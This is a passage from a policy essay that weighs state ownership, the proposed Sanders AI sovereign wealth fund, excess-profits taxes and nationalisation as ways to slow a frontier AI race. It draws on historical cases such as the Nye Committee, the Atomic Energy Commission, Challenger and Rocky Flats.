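A common owner could also make the teams share their safety research, train one model instead of two, or slow down together. In Gan's model of three labs, a common limit on research cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and an owner of all three could impose that limit without a new law. A government also has reason to care about harm to the public, which private shareholders can ignore. But a finance ministry that looked only at the return on its shares might ignore it too.

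State ownership doesn't automatically remove lab heads' incentive to race. Suppose a ministry owns two labs and gives most of next year's computing power to whichever has the better model. The lab heads would then race for budgets and career advancement instead of profits. To prevent this, the ministry would have to fund both labs regardless of which has the better model, and promote managers who delayed a model for good reasons.

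Politicians can also create pressure to cut safety corners. A president who has promised a breakthrough before an election has a reason to shorten testing, even with no profit at stake. Agencies that request funding every year need to show results, and a year of careful testing may look like a lack of progress. Someone would also have to meet Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, and a finance ministry that took them on might want revenue from new models as much as shareholders do.

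### Buying, controlling or running the laboratories

Naudé and Dimitri's plan for a coalition of governments to procure AGI would leave the companies in private hands. As the buyer, the coalition could refuse an unsafe system, and it could pay more than one supplier so that companies lost less by coming second. But a company that could earn trillions by keeping its AGI would sell it only for a comparable sum, unless the law barred it from selling to anyone else. Without such a law, the prize for winning would be as large as before, with taxpayers paying it instead of customers. The coalition would also control only what it could write into a contract and check.

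Under soft nationalisation, the government might put officials on a privately owned company's board, approve large training runs, vet staff and customers, or ration computing power. It might add to these powers as it became more worried. The American government has already used some powers of this kind. Around the time the government was holding up OpenAI's releases, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's latest models and removed them a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

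A government with such powers over every domestic developer could slow them all down together without owning any shares in them, but it might not want to. Governments tend to take control of technology for national security, and one that fears falling behind a rival is more likely to guard its companies' secrets than to slow their research. Private owners would also keep their profits, so managers would still have a reason to get round the controls.

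Charles Jennings proposed in 2023 that the government nationalise AI under a commission modelled on the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took charge of American nuclear technology after the Second World War. A single commission could set one pace for the whole field. But the Atomic Energy Commission is an awkward precedent for safety, because it had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it.

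More recently, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed turning the two companies into public agencies if investors decide that they will never make enough money. Bruce Schneier is a security expert, and his co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator. They would split each company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The part that runs the computers would become a utility, like a water company, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices.

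They want scientific cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs", and would decide how much computing power to use for training by weighing the costs and benefits to the public. They would also aim for useful AI instead of AGI. This is close to what a common owner would do in the race model, although their stated reason is to save money and reduce environmental damage.

The timing is a problem because, if investors had given up on the two companies, much of the potential profit would already be gone, and the state would take over when the companies had the least financial reason to race. Investors had not given up by November 2026, when Anthropic raised about $81 billion. Google and Meta would also remain private, and Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers who disliked civil service pay could leave for any private lab that still paid more. Expecting a rescue could also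 make companies more reckless beforehand, but the plan limits this by offering executives and investors no generous pay-off.

A government could start its own AI developer instead of taking over a private one. Schneier and Sanders point to public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives some support to the idea that a cautious public project could encourage private firms to slow down. But adding a public developer would not reduce what private firms stand to gain from winning the race, and a public project ordered to catch up would be another competitor in it.

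### What the Sanders bill would take

Senator Sanders's plan is much more specific. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the Senate in June 2026, would make each large AI company issue new shares to a public fund until the fund held 50% of the total. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million. Existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control through special shares with extra votes. No money would change hands, so the transfer itself would not reduce a company's safety budget, as a tax on current profits could.

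After the initial transfer of shares, the bill would also require a company to give the fund one share for every share it issues later, including those it gives to employees. Bernie Sanders's Senate office nonetheless calls the bill a one-time tax. The continuing requirement would slow investment much more than a single transfer, which leaves the incentive to invest unchanged because the state shares later costs as well as gains. Under the bill, investors who bought new shares would provide all the new money, but the fund would take half of what that money earned.

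In the worked example of Naudé and Dimitri's contest, a developer that raised all its money by selling shares would invest one unit instead of three, as it would under a 50% tax with no deductions. It could avoid some of this reduction by borrowing, because the bill counts only shares and partnership interests as equity. It could also spend its own earnings, half of which would already belong to the fund, but most leading developers don't earn enough for that.

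Google and Meta can fund their AI work from advertising, but the bill would make them split off their AI businesses within 90 days. A business that did anything besides AI could no longer own an AI company. The new companies would probably have to raise more of their money by selling shares, and the bill would slow them most when they raised money that way. None of this is among the bill's stated purposes, which concern the public's claim on AI's wealth and its say over the technology.

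The bill covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. This includes makers of AI chips, owners of large data centres and robotics companies, as well as developers whose models take at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A well-funded start-up that tried to build superintelligence without selling anything first would fall outside the bill. It would have to hand over half its shares once it had enough revenue, but by then the race might be over, and the public would have had no vote during it.

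### Who would vote the shares

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. One would need experience of AI, and another would represent public safety or national security. Commissioners would serve five years, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

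The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allowed. Directors normally have to act in the interests of the company and its owners, so one who delayed a profitable model for the public's sake could be in legal trouble. The bill would instead require the commission's directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even at the expense of the company's profits, and nobody could challenge them in court for it. But the bill doesn't say which goal comes first, so a director could use it to justify either six more months of testing or an early release to keep the company solvent.

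In a *New York Times* essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wrote that the government would be able to block decisions that hurt the public. He expected it to have as many seats on each board as the private shareholders. If a release needed the board's approval, the commission's directors could block it. If managers could release a model without that approval, stopping them would take a majority vote, which the private directors could prevent.

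Managers control many of the choices that make a race dangerous, such as how many weeks to spend on testing. The commission could bargain over those choices by refusing to approve budgets or executive pay. It would have more power over a company that handed over too few shares, because the penalty would give the fund at least 60% of the company, and with that majority the commission could give orders.

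### The ban on coordination

The commission would hold half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, but the bill forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, the competitive conduct of such companies". Competitive conduct surely includes when a company releases a model and how much computing power it uses to train it. The commission therefore could not agree to delay OpenAI's next model on condition that Anthropic delayed its own. Even if it voted for the same delay at each company for separate reasons, someone could argue that the votes had a coordinating effect.

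This rules out the main way in which common ownership could slow a race. The table applies the race model to different kinds of ownership, assuming that private owners get no benefit from the state's share of the prize:

| Who owns the two teams | Leader's safety |
|---|---|
| Private owners only | 0.25 |
| The state owns 5% of each, with no say in decisions | 0.25 |
| The state owns half of each but must treat them separately | 0.30 |
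| The state owns half of each and can consider them together | 0.60 |
| The state owns all of both | 1 |

With the ban in place, the commission's directors at each company would want that company to win, much as its private owners do. If they put safety first anyway and blocked a risky model at OpenAI, Anthropic could take the lead with a risky model of its own. The commission would have to judge that model without considering its decision at OpenAI. OpenAI's managers would expect this and resist the delay. Anthropic had the same worry when it dropped its promise to pause.

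The commission could still block both models if each was dangerous on its own. It would probably have to record its reasons for each company separately, and a court might accept that. But if no single model was dangerous enough to stop, the commission could not ask all the developers to slow down just because they were racing.

The ban is sensible because, without it, a public body with half the votes in every competitor could fix prices or divide customers among them. But Congress could forbid only those practices and allow common testing periods, shared safety research and joint pauses. As the bill stands, the ban applies only to how the commission uses its shares, so Congress could still set a common pace, but it would need a separate law to do so.

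There may also be a way round the ban, which covers companies that compete in the same market. The fund would own half of the chipmakers too, and the commission's directors at one chipmaker could press it to sell only to developers that met a safety standard. This would affect every developer it supplied. A court might see this as indirect coordination, and the commission's duty to promote fair competition would count against the approach.

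### A dividend that rises with share prices

Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for every American. If a long pause in AI development cut the companies' value by a fifth, the payment would fall by about $200 a person, or $800 for a family of four. People would notice that loss much more easily than a small reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. They might notice it soon, because share prices fall when investors expect a delay, before the companies lose any sales.

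This would give the public a stake in the growth of the AI industry, but not in which of its companies won. If OpenAI took customers from Anthropic by skipping tests, the fund would lose on its Anthropic shares roughly what it gained on its OpenAI shares. A disaster that ruined the industry would also ruin the payment. But the public would have a financial reason to oppose a pause by all American developers, and to want them to beat foreign companies that the fund didn't own.

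Finding the money for the fund's payments could create more pressure. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the fund could not sell its shares, and that Sanders said the payments would come from company dividends while acknowledging that many AI firms are not profitable. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $875 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would take about $44 billion. Private shareholders would get the same dividend per share, so Anthropic would have to pay out about $88 billion a year in total. Its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was only $68 billion, and it made an operating loss.

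For some years, then, either the payments would be far below $1,000 or the companies would have to earn much more. A public that had been promised $1,000 might push for faster growth. Large dividends would also leave developers with less cash for both racing and safety, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. Congress could spend less than the full 5%, since the bill sets only a limit.

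To counter this pressure, the bill would give the votes to people who gain little from high share prices. Commissioners would receive government pay, could not own shares in the companies they oversaw, and could not work for one of them for five years after leaving. Their directors could put public safety ahead of profit. Sanders told reporters he wanted the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which he thought went further than Altman's ideas for sharing the wealth.

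These protections are stronger than any the government has announced for its existing stakes in companies. They would not remove the pressure entirely, because congressional leaders draw up the lists of candidates and need the votes of people who receive the money. The bill cites Alaska's fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue and gave each of them $3,284 in 2022 but $1,000 in 2025. Paying a fixed sum, or holding a wider mix of investments, would make the public's income depend less on how fast AI companies grew. But the fund could not easily diversify if it could never sell its AI shares.

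When the bill's text came out in June, Roll Call wrote that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, and it may be unconstitutional.

### Trump, OpenAI and the 5% stake

President Trump has also talked about public ownership, but on a much smaller scale. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that "pieces" of the AI companies could go to the American public, which would become their partner. People were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Trump said Americans would like AI better if they shared in its success, and he wanted to keep the country's lead over China. A stake that made AI more popular could weaken the political opposition that now gives developers some reason to slow down.

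Trump also said he would soon meet all the big companies to discuss the idea. NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reports that the companies learned of the meeting from his remarks. Altman had suggested as early as 2025 that OpenAI hand over shares, but Anthropic had not discussed it. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that government ownership would bring companies and the state dangerously close together.

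In early July, OpenAI was in early talks about a public stake in the company as political pressure on it grew, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman also wanted the other leading developers to give up 5% each, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that none of them had said it would. Anthropic had still not discussed a stake with the government, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, mentioned the theory that Altman was trying to win over the public or the government in the council's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

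A 5% stake would raise safety in the race model only from 0.250 to 0.253. Axios reported that the shares might go into investment accounts for American households, in which case the government might get no votes. But even a small stake would give the government a lot to lose from a delay. Axios calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

It also matters whether the government pays for its shares, because money paid to a developer for new shares would help it to race. The government acquired many of its recent stakes in other industries in return for federal money, and Fortune (2026) called a stake in AI companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". But OpenAI offered its 5% as a gift, and under the Sanders bill the government would not pay for shares and the fund could not rescue a failing AI company.

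Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI labs in an interview that *TIME* published on 1 October. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He pointed to the roughly $60 billion he said the government had made on its Intel shares, and repeated his opposition to regulating AI. As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have agreed to a government stake.

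A small stake could matter more for safety if it came with a golden share, which lets its holder veto certain decisions however little of the company it owns. The American government already has one that lets it veto the closure of production facilities, and SiliconANGLE reported in July that it was unclear whether officials would want something similar from AI companies. A golden share in each developer, with a veto over releases, would not change the prize, but it would let the government hold back all the developers at once, which Sanders's commission could not do even though it would own half of every company.

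## What happened when states controlled other dangerous or strategic industries?

In the 1930s, politicians in the United States and Britain wanted to stop companies profiting from arms, because they thought companies were making money from a contest that endangered everyone. Both countries held official inquiries into nationalising arms manufacture, and both taxed wartime profits heavily. After the Second World War, the United States made atomic energy a state monopoly. The results give some idea of how companies respond to limits on profit and how carefully a state runs an industry it controls, although the people behind these measures were mostly not trying to make anyone more careful.

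### Two inquiries into the arms trade

In 1934 the US Senate set up an inquiry into the arms industry under Gerald Nye, a senator from North Dakota. The Nye Committee (1936) found that almost every American arms company it investigated had at times done something close to bribing foreign officials. It found no record of any company supporting a proposal to limit arms, and evidence that some had opposed nearly all such proposals. Three shipbuilders had cruiser orders worth about $54 million at stake when a naval disarmament conference met in Geneva in 1927, and their agent there claimed credit for its failure.

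Salesmen also used one customer's purchase to frighten the next. A Boeing agent who had sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton reported that the deal was "quite a stimulant" to sales to the rival government in Nanking. The committee did not find that arms makers alone had started any wars.

Arms companies could sell to both sides in this contest and profit from it whoever came out ahead, whereas an AI developer profits by winning. The closest equivalent in AI is a chipmaker, which sells to competing developers and earns more the harder they compete.

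In the Nye Committee's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936), all seven senators wanted at least strict regulation of the munitions industry, but they split four to three over nationalisation. The majority wanted the government to own enough plants to build all the Navy's warships, armour and shells, and to make the Army's powder, rifles and machine guns. They argued that companies could easily evade regulation, and that any control strict enough to stop the abuses abroad would amount to managing the companies anyway.

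The majority had been struck by the government's dealings with Bethlehem, a steel and shipbuilding company, during the First World War. Bethlehem had made an average profit of about 22% of cost on its wartime ships, and the government later accused it of fraud. A court-appointed official found no fraud. He thought the government had known the prices were too high but had no way to make an unwilling company build ships. Seizing the shipyards would not have worked either, because the government needed Bethlehem's organisation as well as its plant. A government that seized an AI developer's data centres would have a similar problem if the researchers left.

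Even the majority did not want to nationalise aircraft, because designs were still developing rapidly, unlike those of the more standard products they wanted the government to make. AI is changing at least as fast as aircraft were in 1936, so by the same reasoning they would probably have left it out too.

The three senators in the minority expected public ownership to increase weapons production. They thought towns with government arms factories would press politicians to keep them busy, whatever the country needed. If politicians resisted, the factories would be half idle and each weapon would be more expensive, which would be another reason to increase production. A government that owned data centres might come under the same pressure to keep them running.

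Britain's Royal Commission on the Private Manufacture of and Trading in Arms unanimously concluded in 1936 that a state monopoly in Britain "may be practicable; but it is undesirable", as quoted in Hansard (1937), the record of debates in Parliament. The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) gave the main reason: an arms industry has to expand very quickly in an emergency. Private companies kept spare plant and skilled workers busy in peacetime with foreign orders and civilian products. Motor-engine factories, for example, were already making aircraft engines. A state monopoly would have to pay for idle capacity or take over a good deal of civilian industry as well. *British Findings*, a press report published before the commission's own report, added that the commission feared drawing arms into politics.

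The commission wanted strict control instead. A minister would supervise supply, government factories would make every type of weapon as a check on private prices, and companies would earn only a limited profit in peacetime and none in war. The commission doubted that an excess profits tax would be enough.

The two inquiries differed partly because they had looked at different evidence. The Nye Committee heard 67 witnesses on naval shipbuilding alone and quoted at length from companies' letters and minutes. The British commission said it had not investigated the alleged abuses in detail. Philip Noel-Baker, a Labour MP who wanted to abolish private arms manufacture, complained that two of its members had spent a few hours in one company's files, yet had found evidence of a planned £50,000 bribe to a foreign head of state. Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister responsible, replied that the commission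 had the power to summon witnesses and had found most of the charges unproven.

The Nye majority had given up on regulation after watching companies evade a limit on profits, but the British commission still believed in it. The majority also thought the government could prepare for war by storing tools and installing them in private factories when fighting began. The British commission, like the Nye minority, did not think a country could improvise an arms industry so easily.

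In 1937 the British government agreed with the commission that arms production should not be a state monopoly, according to the news report *No State Monopoly*. But it turned down most of the controls the commission had proposed instead. Kingsley Griffith, a Liberal MP, pointed out that the commission had rejected a monopoly because it had an alternative, so by refusing that alternative the government had revived the case for a monopoly. Two months later, Inskip also refused to nationalise arms production in wartime, Hansard (1937) records.

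The main British objection to nationalisation was that a state would expand production too slowly in a war. This objection is much weaker if the aim is to slow a race, because people worried about an AI race want slower expansion. It still matters to a government that fears a foreign rival, because that government may want its own developers to be able to speed up at short notice.

### A cap on profit that rewarded high costs

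The Nye majority distrusted regulation largely because of the Vinson-Trammell Act, which the U.S. Congress (1934) passed to build up the Navy. Builders of naval ships and aircraft had to pay the Treasury any profit above 10% of the contract price, or 11.1% of cost. A company could therefore keep more profit on a ship that cost more to build. It could keep $1 million on a ship that cost $9 million and sold for $10 million, and $2 million on one that cost $18 million and sold for $20 million.

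The cap therefore gave companies a reason to report higher costs. The Navy made this easier in 1934 by agreeing to cover any rise in labour and material prices on many of its ships. Shortly after the Act passed, shipbuilders and their suppliers met to agree on how to interpret it. According to the Nye Committee, their main question was how to increase costs. One shipbuilder planned to charge a $900,000 addition to its plant to two aircraft carriers. There was some evidence that another had moved $60,000 of costs from a lighthouse tender to a destroyer.

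The Treasury would see the final figures only three or four years after work began. To check them, auditors would also have had to examine all the company's commercial work, because the company could shift overheads between jobs. The committee concluded that there was "no effective profit-limitation law today".

Later profit figures look better. Time's *The Profiteering* reported on a wartime congressional inquiry into 19,086 Navy contracts, which had earned an average profit of 7.99%. The sums it gives show that this was a percentage of cost, so the average was well below 11.1%. But companies could also have lowered their reported profits by padding costs. Naval aviation contracts earned only 4.59% on average, and companies lost money on 31% of them because the Navy made expensive changes to its specifications. A government that ordered AI at a fixed price might have similar trouble.

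The navy still expanded greatly under the profit limit, because the same Act authorised the ships and the government paid for them. The U.S. Naval Institute (1966) called the Act, with its later amendments, the cornerstone of American naval strength in the Second World War. One amendment raised the limit on certain contracts to 12%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US to Slam Lid on Arms Profiteering*. The law was still in force when *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981), by Congress's audit office, GAO, described it as outdated and unworkable, though GAO still wanted some limit on profits during emergencies and rapid military expansion.

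A similar cap on AI developers could make the race worse. A developer that could keep only 10% of its revenue as profit would have less reason to economise on chips, and it could earn more by buying more of them if its customers would cover the extra cost. The Windfall Clause avoids this problem because its thresholds depend on the size of the world economy instead of the company's costs.

The Act also required the Navy to build alternate ships in each category in its own yards, apart from one aircraft carrier, and to make at least 10% of its aircraft in government factories. The president could waive both rules. Public production lets a government compare private prices with its own. In 1926 a private steel company asked $69.75 each for a batch of six-inch shells, while the Army's Frankford Arsenal offered them for $31.74. Between 1926 and 1935, the arsenal underbid every steel company on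 35 of the 71 items it bid for, or on 48 if the cost of inspecting private work is added to the companies' prices.

These comparisons are rough, because the government sometimes wanted the private companies to get the work and may have set the arsenal's bids accordingly. Still, they suggest that a publicly owned AI developer could be useful apart from any effect on the prize. By training its own models, it could learn how long thorough testing takes and what it costs, so a regulator would depend less on what companies chose to disclose.

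### Wartime taxes of up to 100%

An excess profits tax takes a share of what a company earns above a normal level, which governments usually defined as its average profit before the war or a fixed return on its capital. *Excess Profits Taxation* (Leibowitz and Zaritsky, 1974), a history of the American versions written for Congress, gives a top rate of 100% for 1918, but an encyclopedia entry, *Excess Profits Tax*, gives 80%. The British rates come from Infoplease's *excess profits tax* for the First World War and Financial World's *Paying the Price for War* (2014) for the Second.

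| Country and period | Tax on excess profit |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1915–21 | 40% to 80% |
| United States, from October 1917 | 20% to 60% |
| United States, 1918 | Up to 80% or 100% |
| United States, 1940 | 25% to 50% |
| United States, under the 1943 Act | 95%, with a company's total income taxes limited to 80% |
| Britain, from July 1940 | 100% |
| United States, Korean War | 30% |

These taxes could raise a lot of money. A former Treasury official quoted by Leibowitz and Zaritsky calculated that American taxes in the First World War absorbed about 70% of the increase in average profits from their level in the years just before the war.

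It is harder to tell how excess profits taxes affected output. In Hansard (1940), an MP worried that companies had no financial reason to keep costs down now that the state took all their excess profit. Sir Kingsley Wood, who ran the Treasury, answered that companies working at a fixed price still had a reason. But a company already earning more than its normal profit would have lost every extra pound it saved to the tax, so he could be right only about companies earning less than that, or those that expected some of the tax back.

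Three years later, another MP asked Wood about companies whose combined taxes took more than 100% of part of their profits. Wood agreed that this deterred production but said there were other aspects to consider (Hansard, 1943). By 1944 the government was promising to credit companies after the war with 20% of the tax they had paid at the full rate (Hansard, 1944), so a company could in effect hope to keep about 20p of each extra pound of profit.

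Arms production rose enormously in both countries despite these taxes. This is weak evidence of how a tax would affect AI, because wartime governments were the main customers, controlled raw materials and could appeal to patriotism. A company with plenty of government orders can keep producing even if it makes no profit on additional items. AI developers decide for themselves how much to build, and most of their customers are private.

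Governments also struggled to decide what counted as a normal profit. In the Second World War, American companies that had existed before the war could usually define it as either most of their average profit for 1936 to 1939 or a fixed return on capital. Thousands appealed on the grounds that their pre-war years had been abnormal. AI developers would have even stronger grounds for appeal, since some have no normal year to use as a baseline. A return on capital would be easier to apply. At 8%, a company that had raised $81 billion, as Anthropic did in November 2026, could earn about $6.5 billion a year before paying the tax.

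In *Excess Profit Taxes*, the International Monetary Fund economists Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) explain that a permanent excess profit tax leaves investment unchanged if the exempt return equals the normal return, but warn that temporary taxes may affect investment. Korinek and Lockwood's tax on rent also leaves investment unchanged.

A temporary, wartime-style tax on excess profit could encourage companies with large profits to race harder while it lasted, the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Suppose Google or Meta paid 80% on its excess profit for two years and 20% afterwards. If it spent $100 million on training a model while the high rate applied, and deducted all of it at once, its tax bill would fall by $80 million, leaving a net cost of $20 million. For the company to break even, the model would then have to earn only $25 million after the high rate ended, of which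 the company would keep $20 million. Without the temporary tax, the model would have to earn the full $100 million.

Oil companies have invested heavily in Norway for decades under a 78% tax on oil profit with generous deductions. They invested more than 200 billion kroner there in 2024, according to Statistics Norway. But oil fields cannot move abroad, so a similar tax on AI might still drive some developers away.

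### Atomic energy under a state monopoly

Charles Jennings models his proposal to nationalise AI on the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Since that had been a government project from the start, Congress had no private industry to buy out when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it. The Act also banned private patents on atomic weapons and restricted the sharing of atomic information. Companies such as General Electric ran some of the plants, but only as contractors.

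No American company could make a fortune by being first to build a better bomb, but governments still raced each other. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three of the five commissioners also opposed it, but President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union, where the state also controlled all atomic work, tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953.

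The American government even created competition between its own laboratories. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought a rival would make Los Alamos, the original laboratory, work faster. The race model suggests that a common owner can stop its laboratories from racing, but in this case the government wanted them to compete.

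The American and Soviet governments both took serious risks with other people's safety when developing nuclear weapons. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government kept the accident secret for decades. Neither government needed a profit motive to take these risks, because each was afraid of falling behind the other.

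Congress ended part of the government's nuclear monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence. The government kept the weapons programme and, until 1964, ownership of the reactor fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations while deciding whether those stations were safe.

These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's safety committee advised that there was not yet enough evidence that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public, but the commission issued a construction permit. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

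By the early 1970s, critics were accusing the US Atomic Energy Commission of neglecting safety for the sake of the nuclear industry. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

A government that owned shares in AI developers and also decided which models they could release would have the same conflict of interest as the old commission, plus a financial stake that the commission never had. The three main AI bills before Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the shares and the safety decisions to separate bodies from the start.

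State control of atomic energy is an imperfect guide to state control of AI. In 1946 the American government already owned the plants, held most of the secrets and employed the experts directly or through contractors. AI developers belong to private shareholders, have published much of their research and compete with companies that release their models for anyone to download. To monopolise AI, a state would first have to take over these companies and their technology, and some of the research and models have already spread too widely to take back. Fissile material was also much easier to monopolise than software, although the most advanced chips may be scarce enough for a state to control in a similar way.

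### Do public operators obey safety rules better?

In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how well public and private operators in the United States obeyed two environmental laws. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and records from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act.

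Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules, and 20% more likely to commit the most serious violations. Public water utilities had 14% more violations of health standards than private ones and were 29% more likely to break the rules on monitoring their water. Regulators were also more lenient with public operators. Among power plants and hospitals that broke the rules, public ones were 20% less likely to pay a fine.

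Konisky and Teodoro think this happens because a public body often has to ask politicians or voters for the money to comply, and can ask politicians for help when a regulator objects. Fines also fall on taxpayers instead of shareholders. Public operators may differ from private ones in other ways, such as the age of their equipment or the wealth of their customers, and the comparison can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. It also covers routine violations rather than catastrophes. Even so, the results count against the assumption that an operator will be more careful because it has no shareholders.

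Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is about what happens when a dangerous industry gets a stronger profit motive. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Most of the sellers were already private companies, but regulators had set their prices to cover their costs. The new owners sold power at market prices, so they kept more of the profit from running a plant well and bore more of the loss when it stopped.

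Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that had been sold with changes at those that had not, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation exposure. Safety did not get worse after a sale, and on some measures it improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns no money while a serious problem keeps it shut down.

This is good evidence that a stronger profit motive doesn't necessarily make a company careless, at least under a strict regulator. It is weak evidence about an AI race, because a power company that spends another month on maintenance doesn't lose its market to a rival that starts its reactor first. It also can't rule out a change in the risk of a very rare disaster, since no American reactor had a major accident during the period.

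### Launch dates and production targets

NASA, the US government's space agency, flew the space shuttle on a demanding schedule. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission (1986), hot gas had escaped from one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals in a joint had failed. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, had known for years that the joint was faulty.

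The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission concluded that they had done so "to accommodate a major customer". The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the engineers' original recommendation.

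NASA had no profit motive, but it had promised that the shuttle would fly often and cheaply. It flew nine missions in 1985 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that this schedule had strained the whole organisation, with too few spare parts and too little time to train crews. The private contractor involved in the launch decision did have money at stake, but the pressure to launch came from NASA, its public customer.

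A state AI project with a promised release date could protect its managers from similar pressure by letting engineers stop a release and making sure their warnings reach whoever makes the final decision. After the Challenger accident, NASA changed its management and redesigned the booster joint that had failed before it flew the shuttle again, more than two and a half years later. The loss of one shuttle was visible and left time to correct the mistake, which might not be true of the worst accidents with a superintelligence.

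The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from the early 1950s. Private contractors ran it for the federal agency that owned it, which was first the Atomic Energy Commission and eventually the Department of Energy. Plutonium caught fire there in 1957 and 1969. For most of the plant's life, the agency that needed the weapons was also responsible for judging the plant's safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no authority over it.

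In June 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, an unusual case of one part of the government searching another's property. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, but no individual was charged. A congressional subcommittee investigating the case reported in 1993 that prosecutors had been reluctant to charge people for conduct that was tolerated within the Department of Energy's culture.

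The department had also been paying Rockwell performance bonuses, which the General Accounting Office found in 1989 did not adequately reflect the plant's safety and environmental problems. Rockwell could therefore profit from the contract while neglecting precautions, even though it owned neither the plant nor the weapons. If a government nationalised AI but hired the existing developers to run it, paying them a bonus for each more capable model could recreate the race.

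## Would it work if only one country did it?

A national tax or takeover could fail if developers move out of the government's reach, or if a foreign rival catches up while domestic developers slow down. The United States has less reason than a small country to worry about developers leaving, because its tax law still applies to American companies abroad, but it has more reason to worry about a foreign rival.

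### What can move abroad

Profits are the easiest thing for a developer to move abroad. It can give the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other offices pay that subsidiary to use the model. Most of the profit is then recorded in the low-tax country, even though no engineers or chips have moved there.

Computing power is slower to move because finished data centres stay where they are, but a developer can build or rent its next one elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on data centres would encourage such moves, even between American states, unless governments coordinated. A government with influence over the chip supply may be able to restrict computing abroad as well. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent, according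 to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that can enforce such limits could also refuse chips to developers that moved to avoid its tax.

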